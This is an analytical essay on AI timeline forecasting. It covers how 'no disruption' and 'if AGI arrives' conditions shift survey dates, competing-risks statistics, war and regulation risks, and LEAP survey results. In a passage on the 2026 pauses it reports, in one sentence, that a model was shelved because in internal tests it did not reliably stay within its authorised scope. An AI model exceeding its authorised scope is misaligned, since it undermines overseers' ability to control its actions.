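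Some statisticians disapprove of both calculations. A blog post, *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multi-state models* (2010), summarises three principles that Per Kragh Andersen and Niels Keiding proposed for this kind of work. One, "Do not condition on the future", rules out selecting the futures in which AI arrives first, because that selects cases by their outcome. Another, "Stick to this world", rules out the world without disruption, because any statement about that world depends on untestable assumptions. The unconditional forecast satisfies both of these principles.

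The second prohibition seems too strict for AI surveys. Sparing AI researchers from having to guess about war is a decent reason to ask them about a world that will never exist. The usual survey wording also fits removing disruption better than it fits selecting the futures that happen to avoid it. But nobody explained the difference to the respondents, and a respondent who first pictures a future with HLMI and then asks when it arrived has already begun to select among futures.

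### Preventing a war and learning that none happened

Respondents can also interpret the undisrupted world in two ways. They can imagine that somebody prevents war, or that they learn in 2060 that no war took place. If war and AI progress are independent, both interpretations give the same date. Otherwise the dates can differ, because under the second interpretation the absence of war is evidence about AI progress.

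In this example with invented numbers, AI research is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without a war, AI has an 80% chance of arriving within 20 years if research is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. A war can break out only in the next five years, before AI is possible, and would end research for good. Fast research alarms other countries, so the chance of war is 40% if research is fast and 10% if it is slow.

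| Forecast | Chance of AI within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Somebody prevents the war | 50% |
| The forecaster learns that no war happened | 44% |
| Unconditional | 33% |

Preventing war leaves fast and slow research equally likely, at 50% each. Learning that there was no war makes slow research more likely, because peace lasts in 90% of the cases where research is slow but only 60% of those where it is fast. The probability of fast research therefore falls from 50% to 40%, which also lowers the chance of AI.

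Assuming that war is prevented is vague, because the date of AI may depend on how it is prevented. In *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis*, van Baardewijk, Garmo and colleagues (2013) mention an old objection from medicine that two diseases may share biochemical pathways, in which case no treatment could eliminate one without affecting the other. Rivalry between states may similarly drive both war and AI research. A treaty that ended the rivalry would remove much of the danger of war and much of the pressure to do research quickly. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose instead to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, so that research there can continue undisturbed. Both plans might prevent war, but AI would probably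 come sooner under the second.

### Does progress in AI make war more likely?

Assuming independence would be reasonable if wars had nothing to do with AI. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* comes closest to this view. It argues that most AI forecasters assume any conflict with China would be largely about AI, but that there is a decent chance of a war over Taiwan for other reasons before either government takes AGI seriously. Such a war would disrupt both fast and slow research programmes.

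Other writers expect AI progress itself to raise the danger. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that a world on track for AGI faces higher risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics than the world in general, and a lower risk of natural pandemics. In their example, Russia becomes more likely to lash out when the United States invents AGI, because it may soon lose its export market, military power and standing in the world. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar case about a state project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). An adversary might threaten or attack the project to stop it, perhaps believing that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war. An article in Lawfare describes a milder response, in which Chinese leaders could look for ways to hold back American research if they decided that the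 United States was near a breakthrough and their own programme was too slow.

The historical precedent is preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects a rival to become too strong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would fight one over AI. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not even eliminate the rival's programme. A government also seems unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over something as apparently harmless as computer research. According to the paper, states might still take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. The danger therefore depends on whether foreign governments notice a breakthrough and believe in it.

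This kind of dependence makes the no-disruption condition matter more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival destroys the AI programme just before it succeeds, whenever that is. The probability that AI has arrived by any given date is then a fifth lower than it would be without disruption, and the median moves from 20 years to 28.3. If the risk were instead independent of when AI would arrive, with a constant hazard rate set so that disruption still came first in 20% of futures, the median would be 22.6 years. The attack moves the median further because it removes early and late arrivals in equal proportion, while the independent risk mostly removes late ones.

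Like the attack, strict regulation probably becomes more likely as the machine gets nearer, because governments have little reason to forbid a machine that nobody is close to building. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect such political obstacles once people fear for their jobs and see computers that can think and talk.

War can also speed up research. During the Second World War, the British government built Colossus, an early electronic computer, to break German codes, and the US Army paid for another, ENIAC. A prediction-market question, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, is about whether damage to the chip supply would outweigh the boost from military research. One commenter expected that it would, because the war would be too short for the research to produce results.

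If a war doubled the pace of AI research, and such a war had a 1% chance of starting each year, the example forecaster's unconditional median would be 18.6 years. Assuming no war would then move the median later, from 18.6 to 20 years. Even without any fighting, a respondent who pictures a calm and cooperative world may be leaving out the competition between governments that sustains research funding. For most kinds of disruption, a delay still seems much more likely than a boost, since research needs chips, electricity and people, but that is a judgement about the world and doesn't follow from the formula for competing risks.

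The market question would be resolved by comparing Metaculus forecasts of AGI if the war came, and cancelled if it didn't. That comparison would not settle how the war moved the date, since a war that broke out because AI was close could coincide with shorter timelines even while it slowed the research.

### Why observed outcomes cannot show the dependence

Better records of outcomes alone could not settle how AI progress and disruption are related. Tsiatis (1975) proved this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, using data that give each individual's time and cause of death. Some model in which the causes are independent always fits such data perfectly. Infinitely many models with dependent causes fit equally well, but the models give different answers about how long people would live if one cause were removed.

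Wrongly assuming independence can cause a large error. In his example, with the stronger of the two degrees of dependence he tried, half of the individuals would live past 6.9 units of time if the first disease were the only danger. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 2.9 from the same deaths, and couldn't detect the error by checking how well the model fit the data.

Imagine an astronomer who watches thousands of planets like Earth and records whether AI or a war that halts AI development came first on each, and when. Suppose that by year 40, AI has come first on half of the planets and war on a quarter, and that AI eventually comes first on two-thirds. When would AI have arrived without war?

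One model that fits the astronomer's notes gives each planet its own level of rivalry, which multiplies both the speed of research and the risk of war. (This is the shared-frailty model in the Aalborg slides, with average hazard rates of 5% for AI and 2.5% for war and a frailty variance of 1.) In this model, half of the planets would have AI by year 20 if there were no war. Another model treats research and war as independent, with hazard rates that fall over time so as to reproduce the same notes exactly. Without war, it would take until year 24.4 for half of the planets to have AI in the second model.

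Other models allow a much wider range. On a planet where war came before AI, AI might otherwise have arrived the next day or never, and the notes contain no evidence of which. We can conclude from them only that the median without war is between 13.3 and 40 years.

Statisticians can get around Tsiatis's result by adding information. In *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), Heckman and Honoré gave conditions under which other facts about each individual make it possible to recover the answer. In *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026), Akhmedov uses pairs of facts, each of which affects only one of the two risks, and shows that data can sometimes refute the assumption that such facts exist. The astronomer might use the width of the oceans between the great powers, if oceans discourage war and don't affect research. Human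 forecasters will see only one outcome on one planet. If war ends AI research in 2035, nobody will find out whether a forecast of HLMI by 2047 "without disruption" was right.

### A lower bound

The exact correction therefore depends on things that nobody can observe, including when disruptions strike and how they relate to AI. A much simpler calculation gives a minimum. Since the chance of having avoided disruption can only fall with time, S(s) is never smaller than S(t) for any moment s before t. Replacing S(s) with S(t) in the integral can then only make the result smaller:

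P(t) ≥ F(t) × S(t)

The unconditional probability of AI by a given year is at least the probability assuming no disruption, multiplied by the chance of reaching that year without one. At a 1% annual risk of disruption, the minimum for year 20 is 50% × 81.9%, or 40.9%. The true value in the example is 45.8%, because it also includes futures in which AI arrives first and the disruption follows before year 20. The minimum holds whether disruptions delay AI or halt it permanently, since delayed AI may still arrive by that year.

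It works better for probabilities than for dates. In the same example, it gives 37.6 years as the latest possible median, when the true figure is 23.1.

If AI progress and disruption are not independent, whether F(t) × S(t) is still a safe minimum depends on what the respondents meant. If they gave the probability that AI arrives by year t given that no disruption happens by then, multiplying it by S(t) gives the chance that AI arrives by t with no disruption. The overall chance that AI arrives by t can't be lower than that, however AI progress and disruption are related. If they instead imagined a world in which war could not happen, and wars tend to break out just before AI would arrive, the product may be too high. The safe minimum is then F(t) minus the chance of a disruption by t, which in the example is 50% − 18.1%, or 31.9%.

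## How likely are the events that the condition leaves out?

Turning a forecast that assumes no disruption into an unconditional one requires estimating how likely disruption is. Allyn-Feuer, who ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, did this in detail in a 2023 essay for a competition held by the funder Open Philanthropy. They put the probability of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%. By their definition, such AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and companies have already deployed it at scale. The competition's judges had put the chance of AGI by that year at between about 10% and 45%.

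They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events on the list having happened, and then did the same for 2100. The two subtotals in the table come from multiplying their figures.

| Event | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16% | 75% |
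| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| Subtotal: technical steps | 1.06% | 56.8% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| Subtotal: no derailment of any kind | 37.7% | 71.6% |
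| All ten | 0.4% | 41% |

Removing the five derailment factors raises the essay's estimate for 2043 from 0.4% to only 1.1%, while removing the five technical steps raises it to 37.7%. Setting the running-cost step alone to 100% gives 2.5%, so that step lowers the total more than war, regulation and the other derailments combined. Anyone who finds 0.4% absurdly low therefore disagrees with the essay mainly about chips and algorithms.

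The derailments matter more in the 2100 column, although each of them is less likely there. If none of them happens, the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 is 57%, so the median year falls within this century. Including the risk of derailment lowers the chance to 41%, which puts the median year after 2100, if the probability ever reaches 50%. Either result could be reported truthfully, but the two would seem to come from people with very different opinions about AI.

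### Where the five derailment figures come from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that each kind of event would delay transformative AGI beyond 2042, which is lower than the chance that the event would happen. For war, they collected forecasts from prediction markets, polls of international relations scholars and superforecasters. They judged that, if the world was on course for AGI, a severe war had a 40% chance of breaking out by 2042. They gave such a war a 75% chance of delaying AGI beyond that year, so the overall chance of a delay from war was 30%.

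They split pandemics into natural and engineered ones and gave each a 5% chance of derailing AGI. They estimated about an 18% chance of an outbreak on the scale of the 1918 influenza within 20 years, but vaccines might contain it, or the delay might be too short to matter. In about 200 years of American history, they counted one depression that had clearly slowed technology, the Great Depression. US patent applications fell by over 40% during it and did not recover until the 1960s. That rate implies roughly a 10% chance of such a depression in 20 years, which they halved because some depressions would not delay AGI past 2042.

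The essay gives regulation the same 30% chance as war, but on much thinner evidence. It lists technologies that societies have held back, such as human cloning and nuclear power, and then offers the figure as a guess. The 10% chance of AI-caused delay, in which an early and expensive AGI warns people to stop, is also a guess.

If regulation really is as big an obstacle as war, the vague wording of the no-disruption condition becomes a serious problem. Suppose a survey respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2043, assuming no disruption. Allowing for wars, pandemics and depressions at the essay's rates lowers that chance to 30%. This correction is enough if the respondent had already allowed for regulation. If the respondent took "disruption" to include regulation, the chance falls further, to 21%.

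Both corrected figures are probably too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, would most likely come in the last five years, so a delay of a few years would often push it past the deadline. Somebody who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2043 will usually place much of that chance in the 2030s, when a similar delay would be less likely to push it past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially. If the risk were constant, the 37.7% chance of avoiding every derailment over 20 years would become 61% over ten years and 78% over five.

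### Does a chain of ten probabilities mislead?

When a forecast multiplies many probabilities together, lowering each one slightly makes the total much lower. Ten steps at 95% each give a total of 60%, while ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and few people can tell a 90% chance from a 95% chance when they are guessing about events twenty years away. A forecaster who lowers every estimate a little out of caution therefore ends up overconfident that the full sequence won't happen.

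Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low. They reply that they tried not to bias the individual estimates against AGI, that some of those estimates look optimistic even to them, and that the same method gives 41% for 2100. The 2100 calculation, which has one fewer step, shows that the method can produce a high number, but not that the inputs for 2043 are right.

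Another worry is that the steps depend on each other. The essay's own example is Nate Silver, the election analyst, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be well above 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they avoided this mistake by making every estimate conditional on the earlier steps, which would solve the problem if they had managed it.

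It is hard to estimate the risks of a world about to automate nearly all work without slipping back into thinking about the present one, and the depression figure suggests that they sometimes did. They put the risk of a depression in a world on track to transformative AGI at 0.5% a year, the same rate they took from the previous two centuries. A world in which machines are about to replace most workers might have an investment boom or mass unemployment, so it would be a coincidence if its risk of depression matched the historical average.

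If the ten figures are really unconditional guesses, dependence between the events could change the final result. If the derailments all tended to happen in the same futures (a war that brings on a depression, for example), the chance of avoiding all five could be as high as 70%, and the final result would be 0.7%. If no two of them ever happened in the same future, that chance would be 15%, and the result would be 0.16%. Dependence among the technical steps matters far more. If the same breakthroughs tended to solve all five, the technical subtotal could be as high as 16% instead of 1.06%, and the final result would be 6% with the derailment figures unchanged.

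A chain can also leave out routes to the outcome. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are general enough to cover most routes, and that they firmly assume only that any AGI built by 2043 will run on semiconductor chips. They also allow for some trade-offs. Their 46% estimate for chips and electricity is an average over seven levels of need, from fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers to more than a billion, so an efficient algorithm makes that step easier.

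That reply doesn't cover possible derailments that end up speeding up AI research. The factor for war can lower the result, but it can't raise it to account for a war that had this effect, because no probability can exceed 100%. The authors could have raised the technical estimates to allow for it, but nothing in the essay suggests that they did. The derailment factors are therefore biased towards delay, though probably not by much, because most wars that reached Taiwan would damage the supply of chips.

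### A war over Taiwan

Most of the essay's 40% chance of severe war comes from Taiwan, which in 2019 had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips. The most important chipmaker there is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that even a bloodless invasion would stop TSMC's factories from supplying Western AI companies, because the factories depend on imported materials, spare parts and software.

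Forecasts of such a war have varied widely:

| Forecasters | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Six superforecasters, July 2021 | Conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years | 14% |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Invasion by 2030 | 29% |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Invasion by 2035 | 40% |
| Manifold, a prediction market, more recently | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% |
| Manifold, more recently | Invasion before 2030 | 37% |
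| Metaculus, for 2026 | Attack or blockade during 2026 | 10% |

The first three rows come from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The Manifold rows come from *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, whose author thought the 22% figure was a little high and bet against it. The last row comes from a page of forecasts in Improve the News' *Metaculus* (2026).

A 10% risk in each of the four years from 2026 to 2029 would give a 34% risk over the whole period, close to Manifold's 37%. But the Metaculus figure includes blockades, which the Manifold markets probably don't count, so Manifold's users seem more worried. By contrast, *Top Ten Global Risks*, an annual list from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, leaves China and Taiwan out of the top risks for 2026, on the grounds that tensions were unlikely to rise that far after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping.

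None of these forecasts covers the decades up to the survey date of 2047. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended the superforecasters' 14% over five years to 36% over fifteen by assuming constant risk. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it ignores the reasons people worry about particular years, such as China's military targets for 2027 and Xi's age.

People disagree even more about the resulting delay than about the war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives estimates ranging from 20 months, the time other manufacturers would need to catch up with TSMC, to about 15 years, during which the world would make microprocessors at the rate of the early 2000s. The next table applies these estimates to the earlier example of a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate and has a median of 20 years without disruption. It assumes a 40% chance of a war that starts immediately and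 shifts the whole arrival curve later by the length of the delay.

| Delay caused by the war | Median |
|---|---|
| 20 months | 20.7 years |
| 5 years | 22.1 years |
| 15 years | 27.0 years |

A war that started later would usually move the median less, because AI might already have arrived. A 40% chance of war hardly affects a date decades away if the war causes the shortest delay, but with the longest delay it matters more than most expert disagreements about algorithms. Forecasters therefore need to know how long the chip industry would take to recover, which is a question for engineers and economists, as well as how likely China is to invade.

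The most useful evidence would be pairs of forecasts in which the same people date AGI with and without a war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* calls for forecasts of AI timelines in the event of a war and describes existing discussions as out of date. Its author accepts models that leave out wars, but wants forecasters to acknowledge the omission and estimate how likely the wars are. According to the post, even the AI Futures Project's "all-things-considered" forecasts did not mention a conflict over Taiwan.

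### Catastrophes and government restrictions

Recent LEAP surveys provide some of the missing probabilities. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its published highlights focus on the AGI dates and give no results for that question. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the next survey wave, which covered catastrophes and government restrictions.

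A catastrophe here is an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses rapidly until 2030, the median expert gives a catastrophe from any cause a 15% chance by 2100, and an AI-related catastrophe a 10% chance. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, a 15% chance is about 0.2% a year. If every such catastrophe ended AI research for good, the example forecaster's median would move from 20.0 to 20.6 years.

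Even that small shift is an overestimate. In LEAP's rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, so most of the catastrophes would come too late to delay HLMI. The slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, is more relevant to people who expect HLMI in the 2040s. In that scenario, the median expert gives a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. On these figures, the possibility that civilisation ends is a poor reason to distrust a survey's median year. Smaller wars and deliberate restraint are much more likely to move the date.

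Governments look quite likely to show restraint. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. Panelists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to powers that the EU was due to gain in August 2026. Those who expected a later one argued that governments would not need to act if companies restrained themselves.

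On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count under the survey's wording, because the models had already been released.

Restrictions on release affect only some AGI dates. A government that kept a finished AGI off the market would delay LEAP's date, which requires a system on sale, but not the AI Impacts date for HLMI, which requires only that HLMI be feasible. The 50% chance of a restriction is therefore not a reason to expect later HLMI, unless the restriction also discouraged companies from training the next model.

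The panel also expects events that could lead to stricter rules. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Some panelists expected such a warning event to lead to protective mandates before anything worse happened.

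### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies deliberately slowed some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training in August and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had better safeguards. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

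None of this comes close to a "major negative disruption" of human scientific activity, so the ESPAI condition still held after the summer. The AI Futures Project's condition that progress be as fast as technically feasible did not hold, at least on a literal reading, because the companies could have kept training and chose not to. The AI Futures Project presumably didn't mean its forecasts to lapse because one company lost two weeks of training. If so, the condition needs a threshold, such as the word "substantial" in "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

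Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra does not breach a condition about feasibility, because the model exists whether or not anyone can buy it.

A pause at one company also delays HLMI only if that company would have reached it first, or if its rivals were relying on its results. Even if every company stopped for two weeks and then carried on as before, a forecast of 2047 would move by only two weeks, which is too small a change for surveys of AI researchers to detect.

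In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies and governments to coordinate a longer slowdown, which could gain the world an extra year or two. This would clearly be substantial and deliberate, but it's uncertain whether it would also breach the ESPAI condition, because its wording doesn't make clear how to treat a pause.

President Trump has so far opposed compulsory limits on AI. CBS News and the Associated Press reported in late September 2026 that he had promised not to slow AI down, and that he and six technology executives had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. His opposition makes a compulsory American slowdown less likely until his term ends in January 2029, but it is only weak evidence about what will happen in the 2030s. His government's order of 12 June shows, however, that it will restrict access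 to particular models when it sees a reason to.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a worldwide slowdown that delays AI by two years. For the forecaster with a median of 20 years, the median rises to 21.0 years. For another forecaster who also uses a constant hazard rate but has a median of four years, it rises to 5.1 years. Both medians rise by about a year, but that is a 5% increase for the first forecaster and more than 25% for the second, so people with the shortest timelines have the most reason to state what they assume about a slowdown.

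## What changes when a forecast assumes that AGI will arrive?

Someone who thinks that AGI may never arrive might not give a date for it, even if a survey tells them to set aside wars and recessions. A survey can address this by asking how likely AGI is, and then when it would arrive if it did. LEAP did this in its eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming that it would.

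The Forecasting Research Institute counts a commercial system as AGI only if it outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The system must do this in every primarily non-physical occupation, so one that beat nearly all lawyers and programmers but was a mediocre translator would not count. The standard is based on how well people did their jobs in 2025, so it doesn't rise if accountants later become twice as good with help from AI.

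In a footnote to its announcement, the institute describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition is harder to meet than the longer version in one way, since the system must beat the best humans rather than the 90th percentile. It is easier in others, since it has no cost limit and a system could fail in a whole occupation and still qualify. Panelists presumably answered using the longer version.

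### From 2050 to the late 2050s

The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 0.8 removes the assumption that agreement will come by then.

| Year | Chance by then, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Unconditional chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

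The unconditional forecast therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises in a straight line between those years, it reaches 50% halfway, in 2057 or 2058. The real curve probably flattens with time, because the conditional forecast takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and another 15 to reach 75%. A smooth curve through the same points would reach 50% about a year earlier. Either way, leaving out "if it happens before 2100" makes the date look about seven years too early.

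This conversion is much safer than the one for the no-disruption condition, because the panelists gave the missing probability themselves. If the panel doesn't agree by 2100, it can't have agreed by 2050, so the multiplication is exact for a single forecaster.

As with disruption, dropping the assumption that AGI will arrive moves early dates less than late ones. The unconditional 25% date is about 2042, less than three years after the conditional one. The 75% date moves from 2065 to later in the century, and the unconditional forecast does not reach 90% before 2100.

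The correction depends heavily on the 80% probability of agreement. If a forecaster gives agreement a probability p, the unconditional median is the year when the conditional forecast reaches 50% divided by p. The next table uses LEAP's conditional dates and varies only p, again with linear interpolation between the known points.

| Chance of agreement before 2100 | Level that the conditional forecast must reach | Unconditional median |
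|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2050 |
| 90% | 55.6% | 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 2057 or 2058 |
| 70% | 71.4% | 2063 |
| 60% | 83.3% | 2077 |
| 50% | 100% | End of 2099 |

Two people could both answer "2050" to LEAP's second question and have unconditional medians half a century apart. (The 2077 in the table is rough, because LEAP's published figures contain nothing between 2065 and the end of the century.)

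The other 20% covers every future in which the panel doesn't agree in time, including those in which AGI arrives in 2130, a war ends the research, or AGI proves impossible. It would therefore be wrong to report that the median expert sees a 20% chance that AGI will never come.

### The median expert is not a person

The multiplication is exact for one forecaster, but LEAP's figures come from many. The 80% and 2050 are the median answers to two different questions, and they may come from different people. An example with three imaginary panelists shows how much this can matter.

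| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Unconditional chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 90% | 18% |

The medians of the two answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median of the three unconditional chances is 18%, and their average is 23%. Panelist C's answers are reasonable, since someone may well think today's methods will either succeed soon or fail for good.

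If A and C swapped their answers about 2050, the unconditional chances would be 90%, 40% and 2%, with a median of 40%. The shortcut is exact in that case because the panelists who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, so the same person gives the median answer in every column. Real panelists probably look more like this, because someone impressed by recent progress will tend to give AGI both a higher probability and an earlier date. So 2057 or 2058 is likely to be a fair approximation, but checking it would require the individual answers.

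The institute has dealt with a similar problem before. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports averages instead of medians for two questions in which panelists divided 100% among several scenarios. Averages of such answers still add up to 100%, while medians may not. For other questions, the researchers pooled the experts' whole distributions, and the AGI question needs the same method.

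Pooling would probably also widen the range of dates. In the first three LEAP surveys, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. The institute calculated earlier quartiles by taking the median of the experts' answers. If it calculated the 2039 and 2065 dates the same way, they reflect a typical expert's uncertainty but not the disagreement between experts.

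For superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute published only the 80% chance of AGI and the median year of 2047, which assumes that AGI will arrive. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance that the median implies gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. Their unconditional median is therefore later than 2047, but these two figures don't determine how much later. If their curve flattened in the same way as the experts', it would be about 2054. A straight line through the experts' figures gives the experts about a 35% chance by 2047, so the three-year difference between the two groups' headline dates corresponds to a difference of about five percentage points in the chance of AGI by that year.

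### A forecast of what a panel will say

All these dates are for when the panel agrees that AGI has arrived, and AGI itself could come earlier. Panelists would first have to hear about the system, see evidence from many occupations and change their minds. If that took four years, agreement in 2050 would mean that AGI had arrived in 2046. The panel could also agree too early, if a majority were so impressed by a new system that they overlooked the few occupations in which it still failed.

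The panel will also change. LEAP began in 2025 with 339 experts, and many of them will have retired or died by 2065, so the panelists were partly forecasting the opinions of successors who haven't been chosen yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains the question correctly in its announcement, but its heading for the result refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", where "it" is AGI. The heading presents a forecast of the panel's agreement as a forecast of AGI itself, and it leaves out the condition.

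In an earlier LEAP question, from the summer of 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match. Murphy and colleagues first reported instead that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the discrepancy, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

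In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. More than two-fifths of that comes from cases where the panel is wrong.

The percentage of panelists who will choose "rapid" is different again, because it isn't a probability. Suppose that 90% of panelists would choose it after rapid progress and 20% would otherwise. A forecaster scored on squared error should answer 36%, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their chances, while one scored on absolute error should answer 20%. LEAP used squared error, but it's unlikely that many respondents worked this out in the middle of a question three and a half pages long. According to titotal,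 the superforecaster David Mathers admitted misreading the question.

The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The correction doesn't fix the data, because nobody knows which question each respondent thought they were answering.

There are still decent reasons to ask about a panel's opinion. The institute told titotal that it wants to score its forecasters, and anyone can count the panel's votes even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that a stubborn panelist who would call any progress rapid can still usefully predict what the others will say. He also objected that the error hardly affected the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it didn't invalidate them.

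But if forecasters are asked only what the panel will decide, an answer of 50% can mean two different things. The forecaster may think that rapid progress has a 50% chance of happening and trust the panel to recognise it, or may think that the panel votes at random. titotal recommends also asking about the progress directly, and using the questions about the panel for scoring. LEAP could do the same for AGI.

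The 2026 question avoids the worst of the earlier confusion because it asks for a real probability, the chance that a majority will agree. The panel would have decades to notice an AGI that arrived around mid-century, so the 80% is probably close to the probability panelists would have given for AGI itself. The dates are less reliable, because a few years' delay in recognising AGI would shift them by the same amount.

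Another survey, *Thoughts on Artificial General Intelligence* from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future research centre, asked whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of the respondents, 45% called it likely, 49% called it unlikely and 6% were unsure. That 45% isn't directly comparable with LEAP's 20% by 2039, because it is a share of people rather than a probability. Consensus should also take longer to reach than a bare majority of one panel.

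### Curves that have to reach 100%

Survey analysts can also introduce the assumption that AI will arrive when they process the answers, even if the question doesn't state it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers to get a continuous forecast, as the ESPAI team had done. Every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, so the fitted forecast makes HLMI certain to arrive eventually, even for a respondent who thinks it may never come.

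Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 60% chance of ever arriving and, if it is going to arrive, a constant hazard rate of 5% a year. This respondent would put the chance of HLMI at 24% within 10 years, 38% within 20 and 55% within 50, the three periods that some of Zhang and colleagues' respondents were asked about. The gamma curve that best fits those answers rises to about 74% after 100 years and about 90% after 200, although the respondent's own probability would never exceed 60%.

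The fit distorts the median much less, because the answers for 20 and 50 years constrain it. The fitted curve reaches 50% after about 39 years, compared with about 36 in the respondent's own forecast. But if someone gives HLMI only a 40% chance of ever arriving, the fitted curve still reaches 50%, which that person's own forecast never does.

Zhang and colleagues admit that the assumption is strictly false. They think it may partly explain why their preferred method of combining answers produced such a steep curve, and they advise caution about the curve's far end. The assumption affects their 50% date of 2060 much less than it would affect any figure for the next century.

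### When respondents could tick "never"

Müller and Bostrom's respondents could reject the assumption by ticking "never" instead of naming a year.

| Probability of HLMI | Respondents who ticked "never" | Share of the 170 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 7 | 4.1% |
| 90% | 28 | 16.5% |

A tick in the last row means that the respondent's probability of HLMI never reaches 90%, even if nothing disrupts science. Someone who was 85% sure that HLMI would eventually arrive should have ticked it. Only the two people who ticked "never" for 10% came close to ruling HLMI out.

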